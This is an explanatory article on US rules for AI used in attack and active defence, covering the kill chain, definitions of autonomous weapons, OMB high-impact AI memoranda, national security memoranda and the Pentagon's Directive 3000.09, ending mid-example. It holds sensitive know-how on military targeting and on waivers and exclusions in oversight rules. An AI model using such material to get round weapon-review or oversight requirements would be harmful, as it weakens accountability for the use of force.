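# AI for attack and active defence: why it is treated as high-impact, and the governance of autonomous weapons

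## What is AI for attack or active defence?

AI for attack or active defence is software that helps armed forces and other government bodies find a target and act against it, or carries out some of those steps without a person. It ranges from a program that sorts drone footage for an analyst to a gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself. The phrase comes from US government rules, which presume AI to be "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for using "kinetic or non-kinetic measures for attack or active defense" that could seriously injure people. Most public argument is about a narrower class, autonomous weapons, which can pick and strike a target without a person approving that particular strike. Nearly all these terms come from military usage, and several have more than one meaning.

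### Kinetic, non-kinetic and active

Kinetic measures rely on "explosives or physical momentum", according to the US Department of Defense's *List of Joint Capability Area*, a catalogue of what American forces should be able to do. Non-kinetic measures are all others, and the catalogue's examples are directed energy (such as laser or microwave beams), hacking, and chemical and biological agents. *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects* (Salas, 2017), an article for American military planners, gives the example of silencing an enemy command post. The kinetic option is to bomb the building. If a bomb would endanger too much nearby, the non-kinetic option is to attack the computer network inside, which cuts off the enemy's communications and leaves the building standing.

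Non-kinetic weapons can kill, as nerve gas does, and they are not necessarily easier to control than kinetic ones. Salas points out that planners know fairly well what a 500-pound bomb will do to a building, but much less about the second- and third-order effects of an electronic or cyber attack. The definitions are also unsettled. Air Force doctrine that Salas quotes classes directed energy as kinetic, and the officials who write doctrine for all the US services dropped both terms to avoid confusion. The classification matters little for the federal rule, because its phrase "kinetic or non-kinetic" covers a laser either way.

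Active defence means defending by acting against the attacker or the incoming weapon. Shooting down a drone on its way to an airfield is active defence, while putting the airfield's aircraft in concrete shelters is passive. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2017) defines active defence broadly, as "limited offensive action and counterattacks" to deny ground to an enemy, and active air defence more narrowly, as direct action to destroy, nullify or weaken air and missile threats. An older US Army *Glossary* includes interceptor missiles, artillery and electronic countermeasures under active air defence, so a jammer that makes a drone lose its way also counts.

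In computer security, "active defence" has a different meaning from the military sense, which is the one that matters for weapons. The Australian government's cyber security site, in its entry *Active defence*, defines the term as a range of measures that strengthen a network in advance, and says it should not be confused with "hacking back".

### The steps of an attack

US forces divide an attack on a target that appears during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. The Army's targeting manual, *ATP 3-60*, covers it in an appendix. The sequence applies equally to non-kinetic means, according to *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a page from The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher of military handbooks.

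1. Find. An analyst, or a program, has to notice something that might be a launcher. Software can go through hours of drone video and flag the few frames that contain a vehicle of about the right shape.
2. Fix. The force works out what the object is and exactly where it stands. Software can compare the image with known vehicle types, match it to radio signals from the same spot and compute coordinates.
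3. Track. The truck drives off. Software can follow it from one camera to the next and estimate where it will come out when trees hide it.
4. Target. This is the decision. Commanders ask whether the launcher is still worth hitting, whether the law of war and their own orders allow it, who is nearby and which weapon to use. Software can rank the launcher against other targets, propose a weapon and estimate the damage.
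5. Engage. The force attacks. Software can time the shot and steer the missile through its last seconds. In an autonomous weapon it can also release the shot.
6. Assess. Analysts check the result. Software can compare pictures from before and after and recommend a second strike.

The second step, identifying the target, is especially important because the later steps rely on it. In American usage, a firm identification is called positive identification. Brookings (2024), a Washington research institute that compiled a glossary for talks between US and Chinese experts, ties the term to observed characteristics of the target: its appearance, its emissions, and whether it answers an electronic friend-or-foe query. If software labels a bus as a launcher at this step, the commander receives a report of a launcher, with coordinates. A person may therefore make the decision at step four based on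 an error that software made at step two.

Pentagon teams are building software for several of these steps. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, looked at 10 weapons and tools out of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects. Their tasks included identifying battlefield targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

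### Four systems that people confuse

The word "drone" covers very different machines and does not specify who chooses the target. The Brookings glossary defines a drone as any land, sea or air vehicle "that is remotely or automatically controlled". A remotely piloted drone has a crew on the ground who fly it, look through its camera and decide what to hit, much as a crew on board would. Even if the aircraft keeps itself level and follows a route automatically, the crew still chooses the target.

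A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. It is not itself a weapon, and might run on a laptop at a headquarters and send its recommendations to pilots, gunners or hackers. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), has no glossary entry for such software, although a program that proposes hundreds of targets may affect more attacks than any single missile.

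The same directive supplies the usual American definitions of the other two. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may also spot potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile to its target. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after a crew picks a target, such as a tank, and launches. The Department of Defense also includes missiles that lock on after launch, provided that the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the chosen target is the only one in front of the seeker when it switches on. That condition depends on how crews use the missile, so inspecting its electronics would not show whether the condition is met.

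An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In the directive, selecting means identifying the individual target or specific group to engage. The person who switches the weapon on may therefore not know precisely what it will strike, when or where, as the Turkish news channel Anews put it in November 2026.

The distinction between these two classes depends on the phrase "specific target group". Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. A crew that sees a column of tanks and sends a missile against it is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the crew sends the missile to search a valley for any tank of that model, it is using an autonomous one. The same missile could fall into either class, depending on how the crew uses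 it. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. He led the group that drafted the first version in 2012, and he reports that the phrase had caused considerable confusion before the 2023 revision.

These are one government's definitions. No one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to the summary of Tan (2026), *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. States negotiating in Geneva also dispute the wording. The core idea, a weapon that selects and engages targets after activation, is shared across most of the debate.

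### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the human's role. The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop watches the system and can stop it, but the attack goes ahead if the human does nothing. When humans are out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it.

It is tempting to hear "on the loop" as a kind of halfway house short of autonomy. Under the American definition it is not. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. It remains autonomous because it selects its targets without them. (Whether a person who nominally approves or supervises has the time and information to do it well is a separate question.)

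Terms such as "in the loop" also describe a stage in a weapon's use better than the weapon itself. For example, the crew of a fire-and-forget missile is in the loop when it picks the tank, but two seconds after launch the crew may have no way to call the missile back.

For similar reasons, one system can change class when its operator changes its mode. Scharre gives two examples, the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships and the Army's Patriot air and missile defence system, both of which have modes with different levels of autonomy. Using the same Patriot equipment, a crew can approve each launch or let the system launch on its own. The Pentagon therefore considers every mode a weapon has, including those its crew seldom uses, when deciding whether it needs senior approval.

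### Automatic weapons before machine learning

Aegis and Patriot both entered service in the 1980s, long before today's AI. The Department of Defense dictionary describes Aegis as a system that can "detect, track, target, and engage" threats in the air, on the surface and under water, so a single installation covers most of the kill chain. Homing munitions are older still. In the Second World War, navies had torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers.

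A ship's defensive weapons can fire automatically without machine learning. Engineers can write a rule that treats an object as a threat if radar shows it moving above a certain speed towards the ship and it does not send a friendly reply to the identification signal. Militaries let these systems fire on their own because an attack leaves little time to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, and an enemy may launch twenty at once. The Pentagon's 2012 directive already allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend against such "time-critical or saturation attacks", so long as they did not select people as targets. According to Scharre, the deep learning revolution only began that year.

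Mines are a borderline case. They explode without anyone approving the explosion, but the Pentagon's autonomy directive explicitly excludes them. They support Anews's point, often missed in discussions of "killer robots", that an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

### What machine learning and language models add

In machine learning, engineers give an algorithm many examples instead of writing the rules themselves, and the algorithm builds a model that performs the task. Deep learning does this with layered networks and very large amounts of data. According to the Brookings glossary, it has succeeded at classifying images and detecting objects, which had challenged researchers for decades.

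Machine learning widens the range of targets that a weapon can select automatically. Radar can pick out a missile by its speed, since few other things at sea move like one. No single measurement separates an army truck from a farmer's truck, but a network trained on enough pictures may tell them apart much of the time. Automatic selection can then extend from missiles over open water to vehicles and people on land, where civilians are also present.

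An engineer can read a hand-written rule and see why the system fired, but deep networks, as Scharre notes, often have problems with transparency and explainability. The 2023 directive added a requirement that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technology in these weapons.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, work mainly on text, so they fit most naturally into the kill chain as decision support. They can summarise intelligence reports, answer an officer's questions about them, and draft options for a strike. These uses do not involve firing weapons, at least at first. A language model that can also send commands to other software could go from describing a target to passing it to a weapon. The classification would then depend, as before, on whether a person selects the target between those two steps.

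### One battery, three modes

Suppose a battery guards an airfield against drones. It has a radar, a camera, a jammer and a gun, and its software labels each approaching object. The radar picks up something small three kilometres out, approaching at 50 metres a second, so the crew has one minute to respond.

| Mode | What the operator knows before the shot | What the operator can stop | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
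| Fires only on approval | Which object it is, where it is and how the software has labelled it | Any shot, by withholding approval | Semi-autonomous, human in the loop |
| Fires after a ten-second countdown | The same, if the operator is looking | A shot, by pressing a button before the countdown ends | Operator-supervised autonomous, human on the loop |
| Fires unattended | Only the limits set in advance: the sector, the hours, the size and speed of objects | Nothing, until someone returns to switch the battery off | Autonomous, human out of the loop |

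Suppose the object is a crop-spraying aeroplane with a broken transponder, which the software has labelled a hostile drone. In the first mode, the gun does not fire while the operator looks at the camera picture, and the operator may notice a cockpit. In the second, the picture is the same, but the gun will fire if the operator is distracted or has six other countdowns on the screen and does nothing. In the third, whether the pilot is shot down depends on the limits someone set that morning.

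The choice of weapon also matters, because an operator can switch off a jammer partway through but cannot recall a fired shell in any of the three modes.

At night the camera may show only a grey dot. The operator in the first mode then has little to go on except the label, so approving the shot comes close to simply accepting that label. The battery is still semi-autonomous and a human is still in the loop, but the AI's output is the principal basis for firing, which is the condition the federal rule sets.

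## Why do US government rules presume this AI to be high-impact?

The presumption comes from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. Its view is that before an agency uses software that could be a main reason someone is injured, the agency should test it and a named official should accept the risk. The rules exclude national security systems, which include nearly all military weapons, so the high-impact category matters mostly to civilian agencies. The armed forces follow other rules, some of which the President withdrew in June 2026.

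### From "safety-impacting" to "high-impact"

Shalanda Young, budget director under President Biden, created the category in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum usually called M-24-10. She labelled AI "rights-impacting" if it affected things like a person's liberty, job or benefits. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. An appendix listed purposes that agencies had to presume safety-impacting, including "Applying kinetic force; delivering biological or chemical agents; or delivering potentially damaging electromagnetic impulses".

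On 3 April 2025, President Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, replaced the memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, or M-25-21 (Vought, 2025). The new memorandum merged the two labels into one, "high-impact", and rewrote the list. Three entries relate to weapons. Item b covers physical movements of robots, vehicles, craft and industrial equipment that could significantly injure people, item c covers attack and active defence, and item d covers hazardous chemicals and biological agents.

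| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Safety-impacting | High-impact |
| What triggers the presumption | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI output is a principal basis for the decision or action |
| Force | Any kinetic force, and potentially damaging electromagnetic impulses | Kinetic or non-kinetic measures, if for attack or active defence |
| Injury | Not mentioned in the entry | The circumstances could cause significant injury to people |
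| Chemical and biological agents | Delivery appears beside kinetic force; transport, safety, design and development have their own entry | One entry for transport, safety, design, development and use |
| Who can rebut the presumption | Only the agency's chief AI officer | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer |

The new wording is wider in one respect, because "non-kinetic" covers computer code, which the 2024 entry left out. Item c would now apply if an agency used AI to attack a hostile control system and people could be badly hurt as a result.

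The 2025 entry is otherwise mostly narrower than the 2024 one. Setting off a charge to bring down an avalanche applies kinetic force, which the 2024 entry covered, but nobody would call it attack or active defence. A jammer that ruins electronics in an empty field met the 2024 entry but would not meet the 2025 one, because no person is at risk. The AI also has to contribute more, since one input among many could "significantly influence" a shot, as the 2024 entry required, without being a principal basis for it, as the 2025 entry requires. Young used the principal-basis test too, but in the definition of the label rather than in the sentence that triggered the presumption. Vought gave no reason for the rewording.

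### The principal-basis test

Neither memorandum defines "principal" or sets a numerical threshold for it. The phrase is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so one decision can have several principal bases. Vought writes in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if the decision does not really rest on its output.

Suppose software flags six frames in a night of drone video. An analyst watches the surrounding footage, compares it with radio intercepts and uses both to identify a launcher. The software saves the analyst time, but the decision to strike rests on other evidence. The operator at the airfield, by contrast, had only a grey dot and a label to go on.

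A person approved the attack in both cases, so human approval cannot determine whether the AI is high-impact. The 2025 memorandum states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action".

Vought's account of risk also covers AI that only informs a decision, AI whose influence the people involved do not notice, and AI that "silently declines to take an action". For example, an airfield's software might class an armed drone as a bird and show no alert, so the operator would not know there was a decision to overrule.

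An agency can rebut the presumption if it thinks a listed use does not meet the definition. Under the 2025 rules, an official writes down the reasons and notifies the chief AI officer, a senior post that every agency must fill. The chief AI officer can reverse the finding at any time and must give it to the budget office on request. The agency also publishes a summary. Young's earlier rules were stricter. They allowed only the chief AI officer to make the finding, based on a documented risk assessment of the particular system in its setting, and the officer had to report it to the budget office within 30 days.

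It seems plausible that an agency could rebut the presumption for the use of force by showing either that its people decide mainly on evidence other than the system's output, or that nothing the system does could seriously injure anyone. Showing only that a human is in the loop is not enough.

### Why force belongs on the list

Neither memorandum argues the case for force in particular. Young wrote only that the listed purposes "in general" meet the definition. The reasons have to come from the definition itself, which includes significant effects on human health and safety, and from a list of seven factors that create or worsen risk. Vought kept that list almost unchanged:

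- inaccurate or misleading outputs;
- unreliable or ineffective outputs;
- outputs that discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic;
- outputs that contribute to harm, including by making deliberate harm easier;
- use for a task that does not suit the AI, or in a setting its makers did not intend;
- use where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible;
- deliberate evasion or manipulation by an adversary.

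Most of this list applies more strongly to weapons than to benefits offices, although nobody wrote it with weapons in mind. Errors are harder to remedy, because an agency that wrongly stops someone's payments can restore them with arrears but can do nothing comparable for a person it has shot. Unsuitable settings are also a risk, since a classifier trained to spot drones over a desert may do badly on a coast with many gulls.

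The last factor probably distinguishes weapons most from other government software. Most benefit claimants do not try to fool a fraud detector, but an enemy has every reason to fool a weapon's sensors and can try again after seeing what failed. Discrimination matters less when the targets are drones or missiles, but it would matter a great deal if software that picks out people misread one group more often than another.

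### What the label requires

Agencies using high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices, and Vought gave them 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were doing so. An agency that cannot comply must safely stop using the AI. The practices cover everything from medical devices to loan decisions, and how well they fit the use of force depends largely on when they take effect.

Two come before the agency uses the system. It must test the AI in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the agency can feed the system inputs and watch what comes out. It must also complete an impact assessment, which covers:

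- the purpose and expected benefit;
- the quality of the data;
- the possible effects on the public;
- costs;
- a schedule for reassessment;
- the findings of a reviewer inside the agency who did not help to develop the system;
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

These two suit the use of force best because they apply before a mistake has hurt anyone. The signature also makes an identifiable person accountable for the decision to field the system.

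Three more practices apply while the system is in use. The agency monitors its performance, trains its operators to interpret the output, and provides human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". Monitoring works well for a system that makes thousands of decisions a week. It works less well for a gun that fires at drones twice a year, because there is very little to monitor, although false alarms may still be informative.

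Agencies must pair oversight with a fail-safe that keeps the risk of significant harm low. A footnote gives the example of an AI-enabled safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm. Waiting for a person to approve the action would be impracticable, so the agency must find another suitable form of oversight. A drone-defence gun also has to act quickly, but firing it can itself kill. It also has no obviously safe default: if it holds fire, an armed drone gets through, and if it fires, it may hit the crop-sprayer.

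The 2025 text is also looser than its predecessor on fail-safes. Young required a fail-safe whenever immediate human intervention was not practicable. Vought requires one "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", so an agency can now go without one if providing it is impracticable.

Under the sixth practice, people affected by an AI-enabled decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Of the practices, this one fits the use of force worst, because the appeal comes after the injury. An inquiry or compensation may help a pilot whose aircraft the gun has hit, but neither reverses the decision as a successful benefits appeal does. The pilot also cannot rely on the memorandum in court, because it governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public.

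The seventh is feedback from users and the public. Operators who see the false alarms can tell the agency a lot. People who live near the site might too, though an agency is unlikely to publish details of how its defences work.

Because these remedies are weak, it matters how easily an agency can avoid the earlier practices. Besides rebutting the presumption, it can avoid them in two ways.

A waiver lets the chief AI officer drop one or more required practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must tell the budget office within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency must publish a summary unless law or government-wide policy prevents it. An agency under threat from drones could probably make the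 finding about critical operations easily.

The other is the exemption for pilot programmes. A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply them where practicable. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out "when possible". That protects people using a chatbot, but it offers almost no protection in a trial of a drone-defence gun, because the people at risk are whoever happens to be underneath or flying past.

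### Why most military weapons fall outside

Both memoranda exclude AI that is part of a national security system. In a footnote, Vought lists three policies that govern those systems instead: the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles, and Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons.

For the meaning of "national security system" both memoranda point to a federal statute, section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the US Code. It covers an information system that an agency or its contractor uses, if the system's function involves any of these:

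- intelligence activities;
- cryptologic activities related to national security;
- command and control of military forces;
- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system;
- the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, if the system is critical to it.

Systems the government keeps classified for defence or foreign policy reasons also count. Systems for routine administration, such as payroll and personnel, do not qualify under the last item on the list.

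The exclusion depends on the system and its use, not on which department owns it. The civilian rules would normally still cover a program that reads X-rays in an army hospital, but not one that assigns targets to artillery. Two other exemptions depend on the institution. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the seven practices, even for systems the statute leaves out, and the Department of Defense doesn't have to list its individual uses of AI in the public inventory.

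The European Union's AI Act similarly does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Two cases: an army missile and a civilian drone defence

Vought's memorandum does not apply to an army missile whose seeker recognises tanks. The seeker counts as AI because engineers trained it on images. (A gun that follows only a hand-written rule about speed and distance would not count, because the memorandum excludes systems whose behaviour consists entirely of human-defined rules.) But the seeker is an integral part of a weapon, so it belongs to a national security system, which the memorandum does not cover. This is true even though the missile can injure people and the seeker's output may be the only basis for where it strikes. The Army applies Directive 3000.09 instead.

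The rules also presume that the targeting software at headquarters is high-impact, even though it is not part of a weapon. This is because it involves command and control of military forces or is critical to a military mission.

Suppose a civilian agency protects a large public event from drones. Its software runs on an ordinary agency network, takes in camera and radar data, and labels what it detects. An officer reads the label and decides whether to switch on a separate jammer. The software is not military or classified, and it is arguably not an integral part of a weapon, so the memorandum applies. Jamming is a non-kinetic measure, and the officer is using it for active defence. A jammed drone may fall into the crowd. If the officer has little information besides the label, item c applies and the agency must follow all seven practices. If the event takes place in a government facility,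 the list's entry on the security of those facilities might also apply.

The result is less clear if the agency buys a gun with the recognition software built in. The statute covers equipment integral to "a weapon" and does not say that the weapon must belong to the armed forces. Read literally, it would exempt the gun from the civilian rules but not the less lethal jammer. But the statute defines *national security* systems, and most of its other items concern military or intelligence work, which suggests a narrower reading that covers only the armed forces' weapons. It would also be odd to list attack as a high-impact use and then exclude nearly everything that could carry one out. The memorandum does not settle the point. The narrower reading makes more sense of item c, but an agency that preferred the literal one could cite the statute's wording.

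The choice has practical consequences at the Department of Homeland Security. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised departmental directive that took effect in September 2026 and covers both national security systems and ordinary ones. The directive uses the budget office's definition of high-impact AI and requires human oversight for it. But the chief AI officer may waive any of the directive's requirements, including its outright prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. That policy includes the budget office's memorandum, which still limits waivers for the jammer but would not limit them for the gun if the gun counts as a national security system. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the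 officer can grant waivers without independent review, notice to Congress or an expiry date.

### The national security framework of October 2024

The Biden administration wrote separate rules for the systems it had excluded. The White House issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules.

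Two of its prohibitions applied directly to attack. The first covered estimates of civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a kinetic strike, including checks on whether civilians were present. Agencies could use AI for these only if they had tested it rigorously throughout its life and if trained staff responsible for such estimates oversaw the work. The second, stricter prohibition barred agencies from removing the human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the launch itself to the warnings and analysis that a president relies on.

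The framework had its own category of high-impact AI, also with a principal-basis test. It borrowed the 2024 list of safety-impacting purposes only for activities inside the United States, activities that affected US persons, and immigration. A system that applied kinetic force against foreigners abroad was therefore not presumed high-impact under the kinetic-force entry, though it could still meet the general definition. For AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the framework referred agencies to Directive 3000.09, which governs how the Pentagon reviews such weapons. Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* concluded that the new documents put no significant new restrictions on autonomous weapons and focused on AI that analyses information and helps people decide.

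The White House framework was useful because it attached conditions to decision-support outputs, such as an estimate that a building holds no civilians. Directive 3000.09 does not define decision support. For high-impact uses, the framework also required realistic testing, operator training and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead a person to question it. Chief AI officers could waive these practices for up to a year at a time, but had to report each waiver to the President's national security adviser within three days.

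### Did the June 2026 memorandum replace it?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, almost certainly rescinds the framework. It "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework describes itself as fulfilling a requirement of NSM-25, and it is hard to see what else "associated guidance" would mean.

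The published text repeats neither the casualty-estimate rule nor the nuclear one. The policy against letting computers make nuclear decisions may still stand, because Breaking Defense had described the nuclear rule as a restatement of longstanding US policy. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which may cover either subject. The loss of the casualty-estimate rule seems more significant, because the rule applied to software that armed forces use routinely and set conditions that outsiders could read.

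NSPM-11 is mainly meant to speed up the adoption of AI. It directs agencies to remove barriers, buy from several suppliers and get the newest commercial models to their staff quickly. It also requires that no company be able to switch off or alter a system that American forces depend on. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates".

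The safeguards in the new memorandum are more general than the ones it removed. AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and commanders remain accountable for lawful use. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon that a supervisor can shut down after a bad shot might satisfy that definition, which does not require anyone to approve the shot beforehand. The memorandum does order standard testing and evaluation methods within 120 days and an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

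Observers disagree about whether the memorandum loosened or tightened AI governance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, stated its view in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) considered the memorandum together with an executive order on AI security from the same week, and saw a more cautious, custodial approach in June 2026 than in early 2025, when the administration was set on terminating its predecessor's regulation of advanced AI. EPIC's description is more accurate for published limits on AI in attacks, where the comparison is with October 2024.

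NSPM-11 ordered the budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to issue rules for AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The White House told them to keep those rules as consistent as possible with the civilian ones, naming M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If they follow that instruction closely, the presumption that AI for attack and active defence is high-impact could extend to the military systems that M-25-21 excludes, but the phrase "to the extent appropriate" allows them to decide that it should not.

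## How does the Pentagon approve an autonomous weapon?

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before the US Department of Defense develops it, and three have to approve it again before troops receive it. The rule comes from Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

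The directive does not prohibit any class of weapon or require a human to approve each shot, though people often think it does one or the other. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. A weapon that selects people as targets would need the senior approvals and would have to comply with the law of war, but no clause rules it out. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it.

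### Which weapons it covers

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through to use in combat. It applies to any kind of force, so it includes jammers as well as missiles. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions steered by hand (along a wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance, and anything that is not a weapon system.

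The policy has excluded cyber since 2012. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber and that the department saw no need to add it to this one.

The exclusion of systems that are not weapons probably matters more. Senior officials don't have to review decision-support software, even if gunners constantly follow its recommendations, but the directive applies once engineers put the same recognition software inside a missile.

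### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The glossary does not define "appropriate". The phrase concerns the use of force in general, so a commander can exercise that judgement well before any shot, when deciding to send a weapon over a certain valley for a certain hour. On a ship under missile attack, the judgement may be the decision to switch the defences to automatic.

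This wording has not changed since 2012, and Scharre calls it a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks. Its flexibility is useful because a rule requiring approval for every shot would disable defences that have seconds to respond. But it gives reviewers no fixed standard to cite if they think a design leaves people too little to decide.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. The 2012 version limited only time, and Scharre concludes from the new wording that the department cannot field a weapon without limits on both time and area. The directive sets no maximum for either, so a week-long attack over a large stretch of sea could comply if the commander intended it. The controls must also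 make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does, and must let trained operators switch functions on and off.

### What the tests have to show

Testers must try the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. They look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI on new data. After the first operational tests, the owners must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, and watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. Semi-autonomous weapons must meet these requirements too.

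The 2012 text required measures to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected. Since 2023, those measures need only "provide sufficient confidence" that it will, which Scharre describes as a softer requirement. The new wording is arguably more realistic, because testing cannot guarantee how software will behave in every situation.

The directive allows for some mistakes. Under it, minimising failure means reducing "unintended engagements" to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", but it puts the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of overseeing the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects this to help answer how safe an autonomous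 weapon has to be.

### Two reviews, six signatures

Four officials provide the six signatures. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, take part in both reviews. The third signatory differs between the reviews because the department separates research from purchasing.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
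|---|---|---|
| Third signature | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgement | The design includes what people need to exercise it | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Bystanders and other non-targets | The design and the plan for its use account for the risk | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design addresses both | Safeguards are in place, with a monitoring regime |
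| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, and engineers have shown that they can correct the system fast |
| AI ethics | Plans exist for consistency with department principles | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

The directive requires approval from all three officials, so any one of them can block a weapon. A working group helps them prepare for the review. Its members all work for the government and come from the policy, engineering, purchasing, testing, AI and legal offices and the Joint Staff. The services can also ask the group whether a weapon needs the review.

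The timing of the reviews depends on how the Pentagon defines "formal development" and "fielding". For major programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, a set point in the purchasing process. For others it begins after the preliminary design review, so engineers can build and fly early prototypes before anyone signs off on the weapon. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even if the Pentagon still calls it a prototype. Using a weapon in exercises or experiments does not count as fielding.

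An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Scharre considers this addition to the directive particularly consequential. The rule is hard to apply to machine learning, because engineers may retrain a model often and the directive does not say how much retraining is "substantial".

### Exemptions and the waiver

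Weapons in four classes skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are time-critical or come in large numbers;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
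- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jammers.

In the three autonomous classes, the targets must be "materiel", the military's word for equipment rather than people. A weapon may still strike a crewed aircraft or lorry, so the limit does not protect the people inside.

The 2023 revision widened the exemptions for defence. Under the old text, Scharre explains, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as its personnel, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text allows them to supervise it over a network and lets the department put a supervised Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. The condition about time-critical or massed attacks does not apply when the weapon is defending an uncrewed vessel, even though no crew's life depends on a fast response.

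The airfield battery would need the senior review because of its unattended mode. If its designers removed that mode, it would be exempt.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four signing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require that it be published. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and follow the law of war still apply.

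### One munition through the process

Suppose an Army office wants a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. A crew launches it towards a square five kilometres on each side. For up to forty minutes, its software checks the camera images for one model of enemy rocket launcher, and the drone dives if the software finds a match.

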